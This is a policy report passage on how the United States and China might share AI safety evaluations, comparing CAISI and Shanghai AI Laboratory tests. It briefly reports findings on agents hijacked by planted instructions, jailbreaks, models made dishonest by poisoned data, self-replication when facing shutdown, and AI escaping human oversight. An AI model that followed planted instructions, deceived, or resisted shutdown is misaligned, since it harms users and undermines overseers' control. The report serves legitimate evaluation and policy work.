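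A government can also unintentionally reveal how capable its AI systems are, even if it shares no evaluation method. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this "unintended capabilities disclosure" and distinguishes it from "proliferation", the spread of knowledge about building more dangerous systems. If a delegate mentions that a developer has begun red teaming its models (having people attack them to find weaknesses) for a particular dangerous capability, listeners may conclude that the models now have it. Some testing advice applies only to models above a certain capability level, so giving it implies having such a model. Even repeatedly bringing up AI-designed bioweapons might lead the other side to think, rightly or wrongly, that capabilities in that area have increased sharply.

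Guest and Williams think a rival could use such information to attack weak points or to act more boldly. They also accept that governments sometimes disclose strategic capabilities on purpose, and that this has steadied relations in several historical cases. They recommend against sharing non-public technical details or non-public information about what a country's systems can do. They wrote this rule for unofficial dialogues, but it matters more in official ones, where participants know more secrets.

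### Four areas of research compared

The most detailed comparison of these risks comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They consider four ways in which joint work on safety could harm a country that takes part:

- It could advance the global frontier, making the most capable systems anywhere more capable. A country that wanted such gains for itself alone would object.
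- It could help a rival differentially, narrowing the gap between a leading country and the one behind it.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. A study of how a model might attack the power grid, for example, requires detailed knowledge of the grid.
- It could give a partner openings for harm, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software or to misuse shared computers.

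They then rate four areas of research against each risk. Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the hardware behind it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are methods for testing models.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps a rival differentially | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
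|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because it confirms or refutes a claim that someone has already made. Two governments can limit what each learns by agreeing beforehand which claims to check. Proving how much computing power a training run used, for instance, does not improve the model. The danger comes from the equipment. Inspectors in a data centre might see its security systems, and a partner who helped design a checking device might build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying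 outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are the best candidates for cooperation because they codify what the parties already know and can be written without access to a model. A standard for reporting AI incidents, for example, would need an agreed definition of an incident and rules on who reports to whom. The main risk is political, since governments and companies sometimes promote standards that favour their own industries. Chinese firms and officials have done this in telecommunications, though Bucknall and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions.

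Evaluations are one of the two riskier areas, along with infrastructure, but the difference is small. No rating in the table is higher than moderate, and evaluations are rated no riskier than infrastructure in any column. Bucknall and colleagues say governments should not avoid either area. They compared only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later work. The ratings rest on expert judgement, not measurement, and none of the 22 authors worked at a Chinese institution. A Chinese official might rate data centre inspections as much more sensitive than they did.

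Their discussion of evaluations gives more guidance than the ratings. They describe two ways a test could help a rival build better models. One is by revealing elicitation techniques, such as telling a model to "think step by step". Researchers found that this instruction improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. The other is by providing a reliable score, which helps someone trying to create a dangerous capability make faster progress because it shows whether each change has helped. Testing a model for false or biased content avoids most of these problems, because the tests contain no weapons knowledge. Work on the reliability of testing in general, such as how to tell whether the test questions were in a model's training data, also avoids most of them.

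Sharing a protocol and sharing a test carry very different risks. A protocol might require testers to switch off a model's safeguards, allow ten attempts at each task and hide from the graders which answers had a model's help. A foreign team could follow these rules without seeing the tasks. A test includes the tasks, the instructions to the model and the correct answers. American officials use the phrase "best practices", which could refer to either. For example, advice to try further training before concluding that a model lacks a skill belongs in a protocol. The training data and settings that worked are part of a test.

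Protocols are safe to share if they cover only what both sides already know, but then neither side learns much. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that experts in the two countries already share a very general understanding of harmful uses and countermeasures, and argues that the United States would benefit from a more precise set of shared practices. Greater precision would bring the exchange closer to the evaluation row of the table. Even a protocol with nothing new in it has some value, because two teams that record the same details can understand each other's reports. It might also lead a team to adopt a practice it knew about but wasn't using.

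### The dual-use objection

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many safety techniques are dual-use, meaning that they can also make AI more capable or more dangerous. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. It works as well for teaching Communist Party ideology as for teaching respect for freedom. A developer could also train a model on a test of hacking skill until the model acquired the skill. Researchers who study the inner workings of models for safety have occasionally found, by accident, ways to build more efficient models, which are especially useful to Chinese developers because they have limited access to advanced chips.

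RAND's commentary also warns that sharing could increase risk even if China uses the techniques only for safety. Better "seatbelts and brakes" might encourage Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously", for example by putting AI that is safer but still unreliable into weapons. Whether total risk rises depends on how strongly they respond. If better testing halved each system's chance of failing badly, the expected number of such failures would rise only if China deployed more than twice as many systems. This could happen in the armed forces, where unreliability discourages deployment. It is less likely with the chatbots that criminals might misuse because, according to Brookings, Chinese developers already publish almost all their models.

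The commentary also considers the reply that China's researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these techniques themselves, so secrecy only delays them. It partly accepts this but says that a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. RAND does not consider that Chinese testers would also be worse at spotting dangerous models during those months, and that an attacker could use one of those models against Americans. The delay is worthwhile only if protecting the American lead matters more than helping China spot dangerous models sooner. That may well be true for a general method of making models more capable, but it is much less likely for a method of checking whether volunteers in a study have cheated.

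Bucknall and colleagues also reply that evaluations advance the global frontier very little compared with developers' direct efforts to improve their models. This is more reassuring about a single test than about a long series of technical meetings, in which a weaker team could slowly learn how a stronger one works.

Some supporters of cooperation dismiss the problem too quickly. Teng, a commentator quoted in China Daily in June 2026, listed model safety testing among the areas suitable for limited cooperation and said that cooperating "is not a concession". He is right that a country can protect itself by making its rival's models safer, but it may still give something away. The Brookings proposal handles this better. Its exchange involves no trading of concessions, so a government can withhold a technique it considers too useful to a rival without breaking a promise.

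RAND favours engagement on less technical subjects, such as risk management frameworks, "if-then commitments" (promises to take a certain measure if a model reaches a certain ability) and lessons from running a testing institute. It also thinks the United States could learn from China here. When the commentary appeared in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still discussing.

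Guest and Williams distinguish between two kinds of dangerous capability. Offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a bioweapon, would help someone attack. Evasive capabilities would help an AI system escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself to a computer that its developer does not control. Testing for either kind can involve making the model better at it, but a government has little use for a model that nobody can control. Guest and Williams therefore recommend technical exchanges on evasive capabilities but not on offensive ones. Even these exchanges have some risk, because methods for testing whether a model can act on its own are useful to anyone who wants to build a better AI agent.

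The recommendation fits badly with the agenda the two governments have discussed. Their interests align most on preventing misuse by non-state actors, but tests for such misuse measure offensive capabilities. Guest and Williams allow an exception when a rival seems likely to cause an accident but unlikely to use the capability. That exception is easier to apply to biology than to hacking, which both governments practise.

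### A ladder of sharing

Two governments can begin with what is already public and move towards more sensitive material as each learns how the other behaves. The easiest step is a published reporting standard, which would not require either country to reveal a task or a result. They would agree on what a test report has to include, such as the model version, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts the model had and who took part in the human baseline.

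A group of governments has already begun work of this kind. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, from the American standards agency NIST, announces a list of key practices and open questions for automated testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the network's members as the United States, Britain, the European Union and seven other countries, but not China. Chinese testers can read and follow the list of practices. Beijing might be slower to adopt it officially, since Cai warned in May that China would not join frameworks that others had defined for it. A text written jointly with China would take longer but would be easier for China to accept.

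The next step is an exchange of protocols, in which specialists explain how they run their tests and answer questions. The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose in Brookings centres on testing protocols and red teaming. A visitor might ask why a team uses ten attempts and not three. Such questions can lead a specialist to say too much, so each delegation needs to decide in advance what it will not discuss. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) proposes that unofficial dialogues take the less sensitive subjects and the official dialogue take the rest.

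After that, each country could test the same public model. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, would suit this well because neither side would have to open up a private system. The teams would work in their own laboratories and then compare methods and scores. Castro (2025) makes a similar proposal in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, calling for researchers to compare data on how systems fail, benchmark their testing tools and find out where they need new methods.

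Parallel tests can reveal how skilled the testers are. If an American team got a model to solve 70 per cent of a set of tasks and a Chinese team got the same model to solve 45 per cent, both would know that the American elicitation methods were better. A team that wanted to hide its skill could leave out its best techniques, so China could not treat a low American score as proof that a model was harmless.

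Castro suggests joint red-team exercises as a further step. When two teams work side by side, each can see what the other does as well as what it claims to do. But the exercise may give visitors special access to the host's testing systems and model, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could tamper with both. They think such harm is unlikely to go completely undetected. The hosts can reduce the risk by using a public model on computers not connected to their other systems.

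The most ambitious step is a sealed test. One country supplies the tasks, the other supplies the model, and both go into a protected computing environment that neither country can look inside and that releases only an agreed output. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of environments that keep test data private. A more detailed output can reveal more information. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question, while a whole-number score from 0 to 100 can reveal up to about 6.7 bits. Repeated runs reveal more, so the two sides would have to limit both the detail and the number of runs.

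Sealed tests would still require trust. Both governments would have to believe that the hardware has no backdoor, which is difficult when one of them may have designed the chips. The country supplying the model might submit a weaker version than the one it uses, and it could not see whether the tasks were fair or measured what the other side claimed. Research on verification could help with these problems, which is one reason to begin it before anyone is ready for sealed tests. Even if the sealing worked perfectly, a rival would learn something about what the model can do, because the test is meant to measure that.

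### An example: novices and dangerous biology

A test of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology shows how the sorting could work. Researchers recruit people with no laboratory training and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use the model. Both attempt tasks that stand in for parts of a dangerous project, and the difference between their success rates is the uplift.

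Suppose each group has 40 people, and 4 succeed without the model and 10 with it. The success rates are 10 and 25 per cent, so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups this small, chance alone could produce a large difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice the measured uplift. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 10 to 20 points.

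The comparison group matters just as much. If its members had no internet access and all of them failed, the same model would show an uplift of 25 points. A foreign official who heard only that a model gave "15 points of uplift" could not tell whether to worry. Knowing the size of the groups and the tools they were allowed would help that official more than knowing the tasks, and would be of no use to a terrorist.

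| Part | Treatment | What a government could pass on | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Summarise | That the concern is an untrained person using a widely available model | Which agents and stages its specialists worry about most |
| Task set | Withhold | A harmless sample, such as an ordinary teaching exercise | The real tasks |
| Elicitation | Summarise | Hours of effort, number of attempts, whether testers trained the model further | The instructions, training data and settings |
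| Human baseline | Share | How researchers chose participants, the size of the groups, time limits and permitted tools | Participants' identities |
| Scoring | Share the procedure | How graders avoid bias and how often they agree | The correct answers |
| Danger threshold | Share | How much uplift leads to action, and what the action is | Any intelligence behind the choice |
| Result | Share for public models, otherwise summarise | The uplift and its margin of error | Details of unreleased models and unrepaired weaknesses |

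The threat model is difficult to share because a vague version is of little use. Testers most need to know which stages stop untrained people, since an AI model that helps with those stages is more dangerous than one that repeats a textbook. But an attacker could use a list of those stages to decide where to concentrate. Each government could instead describe how it identified the difficult stages, for instance by interviewing specialists separately and comparing their answers, and let the other repeat the work with its own experts.

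Even acknowledging such a test could suggest that a country has a model worth testing. American developers no longer give much away by doing so, because by 2024 several had said publicly that future models might make such weapons easier to produce, as Guest and Williams note. A Chinese developer that had never discussed the subject would reveal more by describing its test.

The two countries could share the same evaluation in stages. They could first publish a common form for reporting uplift studies, and their specialists could then discuss how to choose participants and grade their work. For a parallel test, each country could give the harmless teaching exercise to its own volunteers, using the same open-weight model. This would show whether the two teams measure uplift in the same way, though success with a teaching exercise is weak evidence about a dangerous one. In a joint exercise,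 graders from both countries could mark the answers to the same task.

This study cannot be fully sealed, because the volunteers have to read the tasks. The two governments could seal only a separate set of questions that the model answers alone and software grades. The governments want to find out whether a novice could put the model's answers to use, but such a test would measure only what the model knows.

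### Nuclear locks, measured explosions and tests among allies

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

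American officials treated other countries differently. RAND reports that they feared Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, so sharing the locks would increase the overall risk. A lack of earlier contact also hindered cooperation with Pakistan and China, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND therefore argues that American and Chinese AI specialists should meet now, before they have anything urgent to share. The comparison with locks is weaker on technical grounds, because an engineer can describe a lock without describing the bomb, but a good elicitation method is itself a way to make a model perform better. Reporting standards and the design of human baselines are much more like locks in this respect.

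The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 resembles a joint test more closely. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites so that both governments could judge the methods for checking a limit on the size of underground tests. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control agreements progress. The two countries had earlier stopped nuclear testing, from 1958 to 1961, without agreed methods for checking compliance. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical uncertainty about compliance among the moratorium's difficulties, along with domestic pressure to resume testing.

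In 1988 the scientists were measuring a physical quantity, and they knew which limit they were checking. AI testers have no equivalent unit of danger. Two competent teams can score the same model differently because they chose different tasks, and the United States and China have not agreed on any limit to check. A joint AI experiment would therefore first have to test whether two teams that follow the same written procedure get similar results.

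Aerial inspection is a somewhat encouraging precedent for sealed tests. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and the Soviet government rejected the idea two weeks later, according to CNA. The later Open Skies Treaty allowed such flights, but observers could use only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft or supply its own. These rules made observation acceptable by limiting what observers could see, much as a sealed test would limit what comes out of it. But the United States and Russia have both since left the treaty.

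National institutes have also tested AI models together. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. A month earlier the international network had run a pilot exercise using Inspect and Moonshot, testing software from its members Britain and Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues think sharing general software of this kind carries little risk of exposing secrets, so the United States and China could use a common platform while keeping their test tasks private.

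These exercises show that institutes in different countries can coordinate a test, but those countries were not rivals. Chinese testers would need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased American model, and the US government already restricts foreign access to Mythos. A first joint test would almost certainly have to use a public model.

American officials may also be unable to explain some of their own methods. The executive order of June 2026 began to set up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber capabilities. Asia Society describes this process as voluntary, contested and incomplete. No single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, so it is unclear who could approve releasing a method to a Chinese counterpart. Until someone has that authority, American delegates will have to rely mostly on methods that companies, universities and allied institutes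 have already published.

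## What American and Chinese testers measure now, and how far results can be compared

The Americans and Chinese who could discuss testing work under very different rules. American government testers can examine models before release only if the developers agree. Chinese regulators can order companies to test their products, but the Chinese researchers who publish most on catastrophic risks work outside that system and have no special access to other companies' models.

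### The American testers

CAISI, the main American testing body, is part of the standards agency NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and gave it new tasks. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists them: making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and checking foreign systems for backdoors.

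CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026, CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), and developers may supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Testers need such versions because they can't tell from a model's refusal whether it could have carried out a dangerous request.

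The June 2026 executive order's classified process for cyber evaluations is separate from these agreements. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials writes the tests and sets a secret threshold. The government then asks participating developers to provide any model above that threshold for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the order expressly does not create mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that no outside expert can catch mistakes. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*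 (2026).

CAISI's staff can discuss their unclassified work with Chinese counterparts, but the people who know the cyber threshold answer to an intelligence agency that spies on China. CAISI is also struggling. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that it had an annual budget of 10 million dollars, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. It had stopped publishing its findings, and by August Congress was asking why. Two unnamed former officials told AP that the government had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

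### The Chinese testers

China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing Chinese institutions and has no regulatory power over developers. It could bring the right people to a meeting, but its members would do any testing.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published the most detailed Chinese tests of frontier risks. It builds models itself, so its staff have a developer's expertise and interests, but it has no authority over other developers. For its 2025 tests, it ran most open-weight models on its own computers and reached proprietary models through the online services their developers sell to the public. In February 2026, a group at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance published another set of risk tests, *ForesightSafety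 Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues).

Concordia AI is an independent social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. Concordia and the laboratory jointly wrote the risk framework behind the Shanghai tests. In November 2026 Concordia published another, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues), with the Chinese developer Z.AI. It depends on such partnerships for any access beyond what is public, but it can talk to foreign experts more freely than a ministry can.

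The bodies that write and apply standards are the closest to legal power. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets the tests that companies must run before offering a generative AI service to the public. China's internet regulator relies on these requirements when deciding whether to allow a service. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank linked to the industry ministry, tests models for safety. Officials from these bodies know how Chinese rules work in practice, but their tests have focused on the content models generate, so a delegation drawn only from them would lack experience with self-replicating agents or long cyberattacks.

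### The Shanghai tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested 18 models (nine American, eight Chinese and one French). For each kind of risk, the researchers set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" to mark intolerable danger. A model below both lines is in the green zone and suits routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one in the red zone should not be developed or released further until the risk has fallen.

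One of the cyber tests used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges. Each model controlled a computer with hacking tools and an open internet connection, and had to break into a target and find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. In a second test, the model had to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack without help. For biology, the researchers asked models to find errors in laboratory procedures. They also tested how much the models knew about dangerous materials and whether they refused to share that knowledge.

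A new version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates five of the seven areas with tests of 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American, and no model crossed a red line.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 | Update in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No model crossed the yellow line | Tests now cover 32 simulated environments; models still failed tasks that needed long planning |
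| Biological and chemical harm | Most models might be in the yellow zone | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | New reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Training data with only 1 to 5 per cent flawed examples made models dishonest in other areas |
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line | Tests of agents that pick up unsafe habits as they build up their own memory and tools |
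| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A new test in which the model faces the threat of being shut down |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned | None |

These results are already old. All 13 models in the update were available by the end of January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, so their failures at long cyber tasks do not show what the strongest models can do today. The update left out biology, so the biological results come from the 2025 tests, which covered only models available by 10 July 2025. Yet help with biological weapons is one of the subjects Kimmel's respondents rated highest for a government dialogue.

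The researchers were also cautious about the biological results. They said they could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, and that a stronger claim would require a detailed study of how an attacker might proceed. An American specialist could ask what evidence would have settled the question, and would learn more about Chinese methods from the answer than from a zone colour.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

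Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and in September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the largest gaps in ability were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

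When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tried to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in the material the agents were working on. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow these instructions. In simulations, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

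That model, R1-0528, was also one of the 18 in the Shanghai tests two months earlier. The Shanghai researchers found that no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattack, while CAISI found that attackers could easily turn R1-0528 against its user or get past its refusals. Both findings can be right because the Shanghai cyber tests measured something different, whether a model could carry out an attack.

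NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers a newer model and uses nine benchmarks, five of which appear below.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
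| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier, but on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked level with models only two months old. The gap is wide in the first three rows and narrow in the last two. CAISI kept the PortBench tasks private, and few outsiders have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Developers may have tuned their models to well-known public tests, or the private tests may measure skills at which DeepSeek is weaker; the results are consistent with both explanations.

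CAISI combined the benchmarks using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

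The method shows clearly who is ahead, which matters to a government that wants to keep its lead. It is less useful for understanding misuse. The 2026 evaluation included hacking but reported no results on biological weapons or on how well the model's safeguards held. The September 2025 jailbreaking results would be a better starting point for discussing those subjects with China.

### Which risks the two countries recognise

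In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic comparison of American and Chinese concerns about AI. They collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

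The study found that the American and Chinese documents overlapped strongly on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works. They overlapped moderately on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and adversarial testing. Within dangerous capabilities, the closest agreement was on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The Chinese documents contained little on persuasion, and much less than the American ones on self-replication and escape from human control.

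Since the study, President Biden's executive order on AI, which supplied much of its American material, has been revoked. In China, the Shanghai tests cover persuasion, deception and self-replication, which the study found scarce. A research laboratory's interests are weaker evidence than government policy, but official documents have changed too. Siddiqui and colleagues found that TC260 mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one 2024 draft and removed the reference from a later one. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance, lists losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk.

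The framework has a wider scope than either country's tests. It sorts risks into flaws in the technology, dangers from its use, and effects on society. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, it covers AI that escapes human control, biased or illegal content, and harm to employment. It is non-binding guidance, and it does not set a test score above which a model is too dangerous to release. The framework, the Shanghai tests and CAISI's public work have only a few subjects in common, most clearly cyberattack.

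Even where both countries name the same risk, they may test for different things. In the documents Siddiqui and colleagues read, CAICT treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, whereas Biden's order focused on how much more AI would help someone make a weapon than the internet would. A test for forbidden content counts how often a model gives a banned answer, while a test for uplift measures how much the answer adds to what someone could already find. A model that repeats textbook facts about a poison could fail the first test and pass the second. Another model could pass the first by refusing every question that names a poison, but fail the second because it guides a novice past the hardest step of making one when the request sounds harmless.

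DualChem, a new American benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, tries to measure this second kind of case. It consists of 600 chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models, which answered about half of the questions correctly. The best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. The Shanghai tests also cover more than forbidden content, since they include finding errors in laboratory procedures. Researchers in the two countries are therefore closer on this subject than the policy documents of 2024 suggest.

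### Why two scores for the same model may differ

Suppose an American and a Chinese team test the same model, and each asks it 100 questions chosen at random from the same large collection. The Chinese team reports a score of 40 per cent and the American team 52 per cent. Some of that gap may come from which questions each team drew, even though it looks like a disagreement about how dangerous the model is.

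The standard error measures this kind of variation. For the gap between two independent scores, it is √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100), or about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 12 points is about 1.7 standard errors. If the teams' methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in twenty, which requires a gap of about 1.96 standard errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −2 to 26 points. With the same scores on 131 questions each, the gap would just meet the usual threshold.

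The teams can learn more from the same number of questions if they use an identical set and compare the answers one by one. Suppose the model solved 36 questions for both teams, 4 only for the Chinese team and 16 only for the American team. The totals are 40 and 52, but chance would split the 20 disagreements at least as unevenly as 16 to 4 only about 1 per cent of the time. If the same totals came from 50 disagreements, divided 31 to 19, chance would be a reasonable explanation. Two governments that exchange only final scores can't tell these cases apart, so they lose the most useful information. They could compare individual answers by using harmless questions that neither side minds showing the other.

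If the gap is real, the method must have caused it, because the model is the same. The Shanghai report shows how much a single setting can change a score. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b can reason step by step before it answers, and users can switch this off. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it scored 76.7 per cent with reasoning on and 33.3 per cent with it off. But on a test of everyday assistant tasks, it scored lower with reasoning on, at 26.1 per cent compared with 33.9 per cent.

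Safeguards could also explain the gap in the example. The American team might have tested a version without safeguards, which solved 52 questions, while the Chinese team tested the public version, which refused 12 of those and solved the other 40. The higher score would then measure what the model can do, while the lower one would measure what an ordinary user can get from it. For an open-weight model, the higher score matters more, because an attacker can often remove the safeguards.

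The number of attempts can have a larger effect than either. A model with a 40 per cent chance of solving each question on a single attempt will solve about 92 per cent of them within five independent attempts. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the increase is usually smaller. The Shanghai researchers allowed one attempt on some tests and five on others. Limits on time and money also affect scores. NIST says that CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because the instructions, supporting software and amount of text the model may process differ.

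A score can change even when the model and the method stay the same. To combine its general ability tests, Shanghai AI Laboratory rescaled the scores on each test so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 69.7 per cent on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where the weakest model scored 25.2 and the strongest 77.8, so its converted score was 0.85. If the group had included GPT-5.5, which scored 96 in CAISI's test, R1-0528's converted score would have been 0.63 for the same answers. Institutes should therefore exchange original scores before converting them.

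Even if American and Chinese testers agreed on scores, they would still have to work out what the scores mean. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses hacking challenges to estimate uplift, but the AI agent works alone, and without a human baseline the score measures only the agent's own skill. The Shanghai researchers also describe their risk zones and what should happen in each, while the American threshold for cyber capabilities is secret. If a Chinese delegate said that a model was in the yellow zone, an American delegate could not say whether that was above or below the American threshold.

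Testers in the two countries already use some of the same tools. Both Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI have used Inspect and the simple agent that comes with it. In their tests with this agent, though, Shanghai limited the number of messages to 75, while CAISI limited the amount of text. Agreeing on one limit would be easier than agreeing on new software. CAISI also checked its set-up by repeating one of DeepSeek's own tests and getting the same result. Parallel tests of a public model could begin with the same check, because if the two teams could not reproduce each other's scores on ordinary science questions, there would be no point in comparing their scores on dangerous ones.

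### When a safety test is also an attack on a competitor

When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also found four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models'. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the evaluation's purpose was to discourage people from buying Chinese products. Kimmel notes that Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In May, Cai Cuihong warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI and open-source models, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

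A test can have a political purpose and still be correct. If an attacker can take over a DeepSeek agent with a planted instruction, Chinese companies that use it are in danger too. CAISI's second evaluation was also more restrained than Lutnick's remarks. The testers chose their benchmarks in advance, so they could not select those on which DeepSeek did badly. They also reported in 2026 that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 they had found an American model 35 per cent cheaper than DeepSeek's best at similar performance.

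This answers the charge that CAISI's results are propaganda, but Chinese officials may still be suspicious of what CAISI leaves out. It publishes reports on DeepSeek but no longer publishes its findings on how safe American models are. AP quotes critics who fear that closer White House control could lead CAISI to soften its conclusions to please American companies. Others expect closer ties to the White House to bring it more money and influence. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai faces similar suspicion when it tests Chinese models.

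The two governments could discuss testing methods without ranking products in the same dialogue. CAISI could go on publishing criticism of Chinese models, while its staff could explain in the dialogue how they test for hijacking without naming any company. Each side could also begin with weaknesses in its own country's models. Chinese experts would find American advice on jailbreaking more believable if it came with an American example. However, companies may object to having their failures used in diplomacy, and CAISI depends on their consent.

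### "Secure and controllable"

At the World AI Conference in July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". American officials could easily accept those words but mean something else by them. Kimmel warns that terms such as safety, security, controllability and reliability can refer to protecting users, or to protecting a country's technology and national security from foreign threats. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator has to choose between them.

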